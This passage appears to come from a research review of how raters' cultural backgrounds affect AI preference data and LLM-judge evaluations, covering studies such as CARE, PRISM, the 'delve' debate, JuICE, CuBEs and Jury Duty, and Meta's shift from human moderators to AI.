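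Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators did most of this work. As a check, nine other people each rated the answers to 75 questions, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese. These values are far higher than those for hate speech, probably in part because the models differed so much in ability that the worst answers were easy to spot. Only one of the nine was Arab, so the Arabic figure can't show whether a Moroccan and an Iraqi would agree.

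The researchers then trained four small models on pairs made up of the best and worst answer to each training question. They mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not require a separate reward model. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to 150 new questions per culture by comparing them with a human answer. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators.

| Average score out of 10, before and after training | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
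|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, although Mistral, which had the least knowledge to begin with, barely changed in Japanese. CARE also beat general-purpose preference data in most comparisons, even when that data had about three times as many pairs in Arabic or 17 times as many in Japanese. In one exception, Llama scored 3.88 in Arabic with UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had rated, and 3.87 with CARE.

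CARE differed from the general-purpose data in its questions as well as its raters, so this result doesn't prove that native raters produce better models. In one comparison with equal amounts of data, Guo and colleagues trained Llama on questions about the local culture, questions about foreign cultures, or a mixture. The mixture did best on the local culture, but native annotators had rated the answers in all three sets, so only the subject varied. CARE shows that a modest amount of native preference data helps, but it doesn't show how much worse the same data would have been with outsiders' ratings.

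A smaller part of the study is more informative about when a native rater is needed. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which questions they could answer confidently without looking anything up, and had GPT-4o score the best of the first ten Google results for each question.

| Type of question | Chinese speakers knew | Best web page, Chinese | Arabic speakers knew | Best web page, Arabic |
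|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific people, places and things | 50% | 5.6 | 70% | 5.9 |
| Opinions about them | 53% | 4.5 | 90% | 3.1 |
| Social norms | 96% | 2.7 | 100% | 2.3 |
| Everyday common sense | 100% | 2.9 | 90% | 3.0 |
| Language, proverbs and slang | 56% | 6.5 | 20% | 7.2 |

Web pages scored lowest on social norms and everyday life, where native speakers knew nearly everything, and highest on language and proverbs, where native speakers often didn't know the answer. In Japanese, however, web pages scored around 3 for every type. An outsider with a search engine might therefore check an explanation of an Arabic proverb as well as a local could, but would have much more trouble finding out whether a guest in Cairo should refuse food the first time it is offered.

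*INDOPREF*, by Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), also relied on native raters. Two groups of Indonesians rated five answers to each of 522 Indonesian prompts, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.97 for relevance and 0.86 for fluency. Near-perfect agreement on whether an answer to a maths problem is relevant doesn't imply agreement on what is rude. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators were few and came from a narrow range of backgrounds. Since nobody outside Indonesia rated the answers, the dataset doesn't show how Indonesian preferences differ from anyone else's.

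### The same answers in five countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because they rated answers to their own prompts, their ratings are the preference equivalent of first-party labels, and nobody had to guess what a prompt meant or what its writer wanted.

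Each prompt in this design had only one rater, so PRISM can't show how a Kenyan and a Briton would judge the same answer. If average ratings differ between Kenyan and British participants, they may simply have asked about different things. The sample also leans towards white, Western and educated people. Before the conversations, participants rated what they wanted from an AI model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and the ratings varied widely. A rater's background therefore probably matters more for a question about marriage than for one about chemistry.

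*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, showed people in five countries the same answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. For example, one answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer comfort from faith and another might offer secular advice. On one scale, choosing the traditional answer scored 0, the balanced one 0.5 and the secular one 1, and each person's score was the average over their choices. A second scale ran from economic and physical security to individual autonomy.

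In all five countries, scores on both scales clustered around the middle, but many people leaned clearly towards each end. D3CODE also found that what people find offensive varies far more between individuals than between countries. Hiring Indians to judge answers for Indian users should help with knowledge of India, but it won't settle whether a particular user wants the religious answer.

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. If all the answers are secular, a devout Brazilian and an atheist from Paris may well make the same choice, and the data will record no difference between them. The study also found that 21 leading models mostly wrote secular answers that favoured autonomy. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values"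 raised that share to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% of all comparisons include the annotator's explanation of the choice. Those explanations could reveal misreadings that can't be seen from the choice alone.

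### Raters whose answers are unstable

Ghafouri and colleagues studied annotators without real opinions, using PRISM and a dataset about harm called PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100 and reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers say the inconsistency was biased in one direction, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not cancel it out.

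Ghafouri and colleagues removed people for contradicting themselves, regardless of their country, so the 18.6% does not measure cultural error. A Texan may rate answers about Texas inconsistently because she is tired or has never thought about the question. An outsider who misreads a slur the same way every time would stay in the data. Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts. When nine people split five to four, removing two at random reverses the majority 28% of the time.

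People probably give less stable answers about places they don't know. Researchers could test this by showing raters the same comparisons twice, a few weeks apart, with half about the rater's own country and half about another. If raters contradict themselves more often on the foreign half, some of the instability comes from cultural distance.

### Whether African English explains "delve"

One popular claim is that ChatGPT overuses words such as "delve" because of its raters' backgrounds. In PubMed, a database of biomedical research, the frequency of "delves" in abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, apparently because scientists were writing with ChatGPT. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) discuss Alex Hern's explanation, from a Guardian column, that such words may be more common in the English of the people who rate AI answers, for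 example in Nigeria. If so, these raters would prefer answers that sound like good formal English to them, and training would exaggerate the preference.

Juzek and Ward looked for "delve" and 20 similar words in the International Corpus of English, which collects texts from many countries, and found no variety of English in which they were especially common. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because most parts of the corpus have only about a million words. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in PubMed in 2020, and at that rate a sample of a million words would contain it about once or not at all. The corpus might not show a difference even if Nigerians used the word three times as often as the British.

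It is also unclear how many of ChatGPT's raters were African. Among the InstructGPT raters who gave their nationality, one was Zimbabwean and none was Nigerian or Kenyan, but OpenAI may have used different raters for ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward cite a 2023 Time report that Kenyan workers helped make ChatGPT less toxic, though labelling toxic text is a different job from ranking answers.

Juzek and Ward's first experiment tested whether raters like words such as "delve" and "surpasses". They had ChatGPT rewrite scientific abstracts with and without these words, and asked 201 people in India which version they preferred. Overall, participants slightly favoured the version without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they clearly preferred the version without it. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had come to associate "delve"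 with AI. The method also biased the comparison against these words, because forcing "surpasses" into an abstract where it doesn't fit makes the abstract worse.

For the 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. They had Meta's Llama write hundreds of versions of each abstract, then paired versions containing many words typical of trained models with versions containing few, so this time the words occurred naturally. After excluding 47% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 choices. Participants picked the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.1 in a reward model's scores.

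Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them and they all concerned the same pool of 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, and the reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is then only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, which could well be chance. (The very small p-value they report for this model tests whether the share differs from zero, not from one half.)

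Even a firm result would not prove the claim about African English. The researchers removed every version containing "delve" or any of 20 other notorious words, so the experiment didn't test "delve". It also had no American or British participants. People anywhere who skim an unfamiliar abstract may take an impressive word as a sign of quality, and Juzek and Ward say they can't separate this effect from those of age, dialect or location. Giving the same pairs to raters in Lagos, Delhi and Chicago would be a simple next step.

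If Nigerian raters did turn out to like "delve" more than Americans do, that would be a difference in norms rather than a mistake, since the word is correct English. American and British readers who find it irritating would be using a product tuned to other people's taste.

### Which moderation errors should carry over

Unlike a moderator, who judges what a user wrote, a preference rater judges what a model wrote. The rater still has to understand the user's prompt to do so, and many misunderstandings probably begin with the prompt.

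Ecuadorians often use the word "cholo" affectionately. If a user in Quito asks for a birthday message to "mi cholo", and one answer is warm while the other explains that the word is offensive, a rater who knows only the insult will prefer the explanation. Raters can also make the opposite error with a coded slur. If a user asks for jokes about a group under its newest insulting nickname, a rater who doesn't recognise the nickname may reward the funniest answer. Moderators make the same comprehension errors, but in preference data these errors help to teach a model how to respond to later users.

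Raters are also likely to misread sarcasm in users' messages, as they do in posts. Joshi's Indian annotators took "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" as sincere, and a rater who did the same would prefer an answer that congratulates the user on the free afternoon. A rater outside Kenya may favour an answer that sorts the country's parties into left and right because it is clear and uses familiar categories, though a Kenyan might find it useless.

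The most serious problem is probably that a chatbot's false answer about a local custom is usually as well written as a correct one, so annotators can miss the error. Moderators seldom face this problem because they rarely have to decide whether a post is true. Juzek and Ward cite research showing that human evaluators tend to put style ahead of content. NVIDIA encouraged its annotators to check facts online, which should catch many errors about history or literature, but CARE's results suggest that searching would help much less with social norms.

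Other moderation errors may carry over only weakly to preference data. Models tend to answer in a standard form of a language, so confusion between dialects will mostly affect how raters read prompts. Developers also train models not to use slurs, so the answers contain fewer for raters to miss. NVIDIA's annotators had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, while Sama's moderators had 50 seconds per post and could not browse the internet. Many prompts ask for code or a summary, where the rater's country hardly matters. When outsiders merely guess, they weaken the insiders' preference in the data but don't reverse it.

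Errors in preference data are harder to discover than errors in content moderation. Someone whose post is deleted can complain, and an oversight board may eventually ask how many people reviewed it. When a rater in another country chooses the wrong birthday message, nobody outside the project knows, so nobody complains.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers move between safety labelling and preference ranking at the same vendors, and that the strain of reading disturbing material could affect which answers they reward. Their paper has no data to test this hypothesis. They also point out that averaging does not remove a bias most raters share, which applies to cultural misreadings too.

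### Training a reward model on each group

No study described here had insiders and outsiders rank the same answers and then trained a reward model on each group's rankings. The closest is Joshi and colleagues' test with sarcasm classifiers, where labels from Indian annotators gave slightly worse results than labels from Americans, but the difference was not significant. How much mismatched raters harm a chatbot therefore still has to be inferred from moderation studies and arithmetic.

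Kiswahili would suit such an experiment because Kenyans and Tanzanians can read the same answers and already judge each other's posts. Two groups of Tanzanians and one group of Kenyans could rank the same answers to prompts written in Tanzania. The researchers would train a reward model on each group's rankings and test how well each model predicted the choices of other Tanzanians. The difference between the two Tanzanian models would show how much reward models differ by chance. With 1,000 test comparisons and accuracies around 75%, a gap of four percentage points between the Kenyan model and the other two would be fairly clear evidence of a difference.

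The researchers could then explain the Tanzanian references to the Kenyan raters and have them rank the answers again, to separate misunderstandings from differences in norms. Community Alignment might allow a cheaper first attempt, since at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. That would work only if enough of those prompts had raters from more than one country.

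## Tests of AI models as raters of unfamiliar cultures

Language models now do much of the rating that people in other countries used to do. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI handled half of Meta's content review by June 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) says the company is cutting back on outsourcing firms and names Accenture as one that has supplied moderators. Accenture staff in Manila once reviewed Burmese content in English. AI developers also use LLM judges to test and train chatbots. A model can be an outsider too, because it may know what a word means without knowing how local people react to it.

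### Cultural errors that native speakers noticed

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether LLM judges notice what seems wrong to a local reader. The researchers had three models write stories, suggest ideas and give advice about everyday life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two LLM judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked the errors in each of the 1,050 answers. An error counted only if every native speaker who checked it agreed. One Indonesian story, for example, described the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, though many Indonesians associate it with spirits and death.

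Ten models then searched the answers for errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the confirmed errors, and 46% of the passages it marked matched a confirmed error (F1 0.51). Some of its other marks may have been right, since the native speakers did not try to list every error. But no model caught more than 48% of the errors that native speakers had found themselves.

| Type of error | Share caught by each of the six best models |
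|---|---|
| Grammar, spelling and wrong words | 36–72% |
| False facts about a culture | 38–69% |
| Wrong associations, as with jasmine | 25–55% |
| Treating a custom as broader or narrower than it is | 28–47% |
| Leaving out something a local would expect | 19–31% |

Web searches did not solve the problem. One answer used "han", a Korean word for collective grief, as if it referred specifically to mourning the dead. A search confirmed the definition but did not show that the usage was odd. When the researchers tried to find errors by checking each cultural claim against Google results, the F1 score was only 0.12.

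The native speakers sometimes disagreed with each other too. They upheld 64% of each other's marks on American answers and 87% on Bengali ones, compared with 84% to 93% of the models' marks. The models mostly marked plain mistakes, which are easy to confirm, so these rates don't mean that they knew the cultures better. But they were very thorough. In Bengali, Gemini 3 Pro marked 9.5 errors per answer, compared with 2.9 for people, and the native speakers upheld 91% of Gemini's marks.

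*JuICE* does not report what share of the errors found by one native speaker would also be found by a second who had not been shown them. If that share were also about half, a model that caught 48% would be doing as well as a second native speaker.

Most of the judges missed errors more often than they flagged errors that weren't there. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged one sentence at a time, 77% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, but it caught only 24% of the faulty ones. Giving Gemma 4 definitions and examples of each type of error raised the share of errors it caught from 34% to 39%, but the share of its marks that were right fell from 60% to 52%, so the guidance seems to have made it mark more errors without making it much more accurate. Every prompt included the original request, from which the judge could infer the country, so the study can't show what naming the culture adds.

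On Korean answers, the Korean-focused EXAONE did worse than Gemma 4, a model of about the same size, scoring an F1 of 0.24 to Gemma's 0.40.

### Chatbot behaviour judged in twelve countries

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) compared AI models' ratings with people's ratings of faults in a chatbot's behaviour, such as political bias, stereotyping or encouraging a user's delusions. Five people in each of 12 countries rated 31 short English texts set in their own country. In one text from the Philippines, a user blames an illness on "usog", a folk belief. The chatbot rejects this explanation but helps the user keep a log of the visit and the symptoms for a doctor. Raters judged whether the chatbot encouraged a delusion, partly did so, or did not.

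Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both reached a weighted kappa of 0.63 with the majority label in each country. Gemini's label matched the majority's 67.7% of the time. The human annotators agreed with each other much less, with a kappa of 0.28 overall, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria.

These results don't show that the models understood these countries better than the people who live there. A majority is easier to match than an individual because voting removes some of the individual variation. Suppose 70% of people in a country would answer "yes" to a question and the rest "no". Two people chosen at random would agree 58% of the time, but a model that always answers "yes" would match the majority of a five-person panel 84% of the time. A fairer test would compare how often the model and a sixth person from the same country match the panel's majority.

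Ayad and colleagues found that the AI judges erred towards an average view and changed their labels less from country to country than people did. People in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for instance, were stricter about stereotypes. But people in each country rated that country's own texts, so the Pakistani texts may have contained worse stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the texts and a reason for each possible answer, which could have influenced people and models towards the same choice.

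The study shows that naming a country changes the behaviour being judged. In simulated conversations with no country specified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 out of 10 for political bias, but its average across the 12 countries was 2.7. The conversations without a country tended to be about American party politics, while those set elsewhere raised issues such as religion and colonialism. The drop therefore provides little evidence about whether the judge became more accurate, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of telling a judge which culture to consider.

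### Images that divide Americans and Chinese

In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American raters, five Chinese raters and six models scored the same 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture from 1 to 5. Half the images showed American settings and half showed Chinese ones. The questions were about opinions rather than facts. For example, convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in China.

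Each group was consistent, with an alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese raters, but the correlation between the groups was slightly negative (−0.12). The researchers had chosen many of the images to divide the two groups, so Americans and Chinese people probably agree more than this in everyday life.

| Average distance in points | From American raters | From Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
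| Models, American images | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Models, Chinese images | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| Raters from the other country, American images | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Raters from the other country, Chinese images | 2.16 | 2.16 |

On Chinese images, the models' ratings were much closer to the Chinese raters' than to the Americans'. The main reason seems to be that the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, even to images that the Americans rated that low, and the Chinese raters usually scored those images higher than the Americans did. In contrast, Bui and colleagues found in 2024 that models labelling memes agreed more with Americans.

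Naming a culture in the prompt helped a little. On a scale where −1 is the Chinese consensus and +1 the American one, the models averaged −0.35 on Chinese images across all prompts and −0.20 when told to answer as an American. Only Llama 4 Scout averaged above zero. Writing the prompt in Chinese or describing the imaginary American in more detail made hardly any difference. Adding five rated example images moved the average further from the American consensus, to between −0.40 and −0.44, even when the ratings came from Americans. Results also differed little between models made by American and Chinese companies.

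The researchers conclude that the judges have two separate faults: they avoid low scores, and they lean towards one culture. The evidence for the lean is weaker, because even the most effective American prompt produced a 1 or a 2 on only 22% to 27% of the images that Americans scored that low. The remaining lean could still be due to the judges avoiding low scores. The dataset could help to settle this, because both groups gave high scores to 227 images and low scores to 39. Rescaling each model's scores against these images, as survey researchers do with anchoring vignettes, would show whether any lean remains.

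### When judges are too generous

AI models also scored generously in other tests. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models and 19 people from five African communities scored illustrated AI stories about living with diabetes. The models' scores correlated strongly with those of Luo raters (0.82 to 0.89) but not significantly with those of amaXhosa raters. For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the models scored the stories 35 to 45 points too high on a 100-point scale. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a Gemini judge gave higher average scores than the human annotator on all four criteria, and agreement between the two ranged from 0.10 to 0.83 (weighted kappa).

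Judges can also be too strict, especially when they have a written standard to apply. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two models and three people judged whether answers followed a documented cultural norm. The models matched about 86% of the human labels and were usually stricter than the people when they disagreed. People also agree much more when they have detailed guidelines, as Röttger and colleagues found with hate speech. But a written norm helps a judge only if it is right and covers the case, and *JuICE* suggests that many cultural errors are hard to write rules for.

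### Models compared with human outsiders

*Jury Duty* allows a rough comparison with human outsiders. On both sets of images, the models' ratings were closer to those of each country's raters than the other country's ratings were. But a model can achieve this without cultural knowledge if its ratings fall between those of two groups that disagree. If Americans give an image 1 and Chinese raters give it 5, a model that always answers 3 is two points from each, while the groups are four points apart. The human raters were also giving their own opinions, and they might have come closer if the researchers had asked them to predict the other country's ratings.

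A better test would have Americans look for errors in the Indonesian answers from *JuICE* and Indonesians look for errors in the American ones. Both groups would probably miss many of the unexpected associations, but perhaps not the same ones the models miss.

Repeated errors are the models' biggest disadvantage. If five human outsiders each have a 40% chance of recognising a coded slur, at least one of them will recognise it 92% of the time, and a project can follow up the disagreement. A model that can't recognise the slur will miss it in all five runs. Using different models may not help either. The judges that overrated the Xichangana stories came from four developers, but all made the same kind of error.

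On the other hand, a repeated error is easier to correct in a model. A developer can explain a new slur once, in the model's instructions, while an outsourcing firm has to teach every moderator and then their replacements. This should work best for facts. The American prompts in *Jury Duty* suggest that making a model adopt another group's standards is harder.

### The case for using models

The best argument for using models is that they can cover more languages. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier technology covered about 80 languages. Facebook once had a single reviewer for Burmese, and Sama had nobody assigned to Tigrinya for the first months of the Tigray war. In such cases, without a model, even an imperfect one, there may be nobody to review a post.

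Models are also cheap. Ayad and colleagues paid about $3,000 for the final 1,860 human labels, or $1.63 each. All their model use, including simulating and scoring about 9,000 conversations, cost $1,300. A model can also read all of a post that a moderator has only 30 seconds to judge.

AI models may already be more accurate than human moderators on average. Meta says its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta employees quoted in the same article say the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both claims could be true. Suppose human moderators are wrong 10% of the time in every language, while the models are wrong 8% of the time in widely used languages and 22% of the time in less common ones. If the less common languages make up 5%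 of posts, the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people overall, but more than twice as many in those languages.

Meta's averages therefore can't show whether a Tanzanian or a Burmese user is better off. A system can also cover a language but perform poorly in it, like the classifiers that missed most hate speech in Afan Oromo. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), models only had to judge whether an answer complied with a request or refused it. They matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but less often in Igbo.

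Models are improving quickly, so the error rates in these studies may soon be out of date. In *JuICE*, F1 rose from 0.08 for the smallest version of Gemma 4 to 0.43 for the largest, which suggests that more capable models will find more errors. Training a model for the task may help too. In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) built a judge that could tell whether a text contained a cultural error about 80% of the time, over ten percentage points better than GPT-5. But the errors in the test were mostly wrong quiz answers and mistakes deliberately added using another model, which may be easier to spot than the ones chatbots make naturally.

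If no raters are available for a language, nobody can check the model's ratings in it, but a few raters are enough to find a large error. The Xichangana result came from a handful of raters and about 40 stories. A company that can't hire enough Xichangana speakers to moderate every post could still pay a few to test the model before it starts deleting posts.
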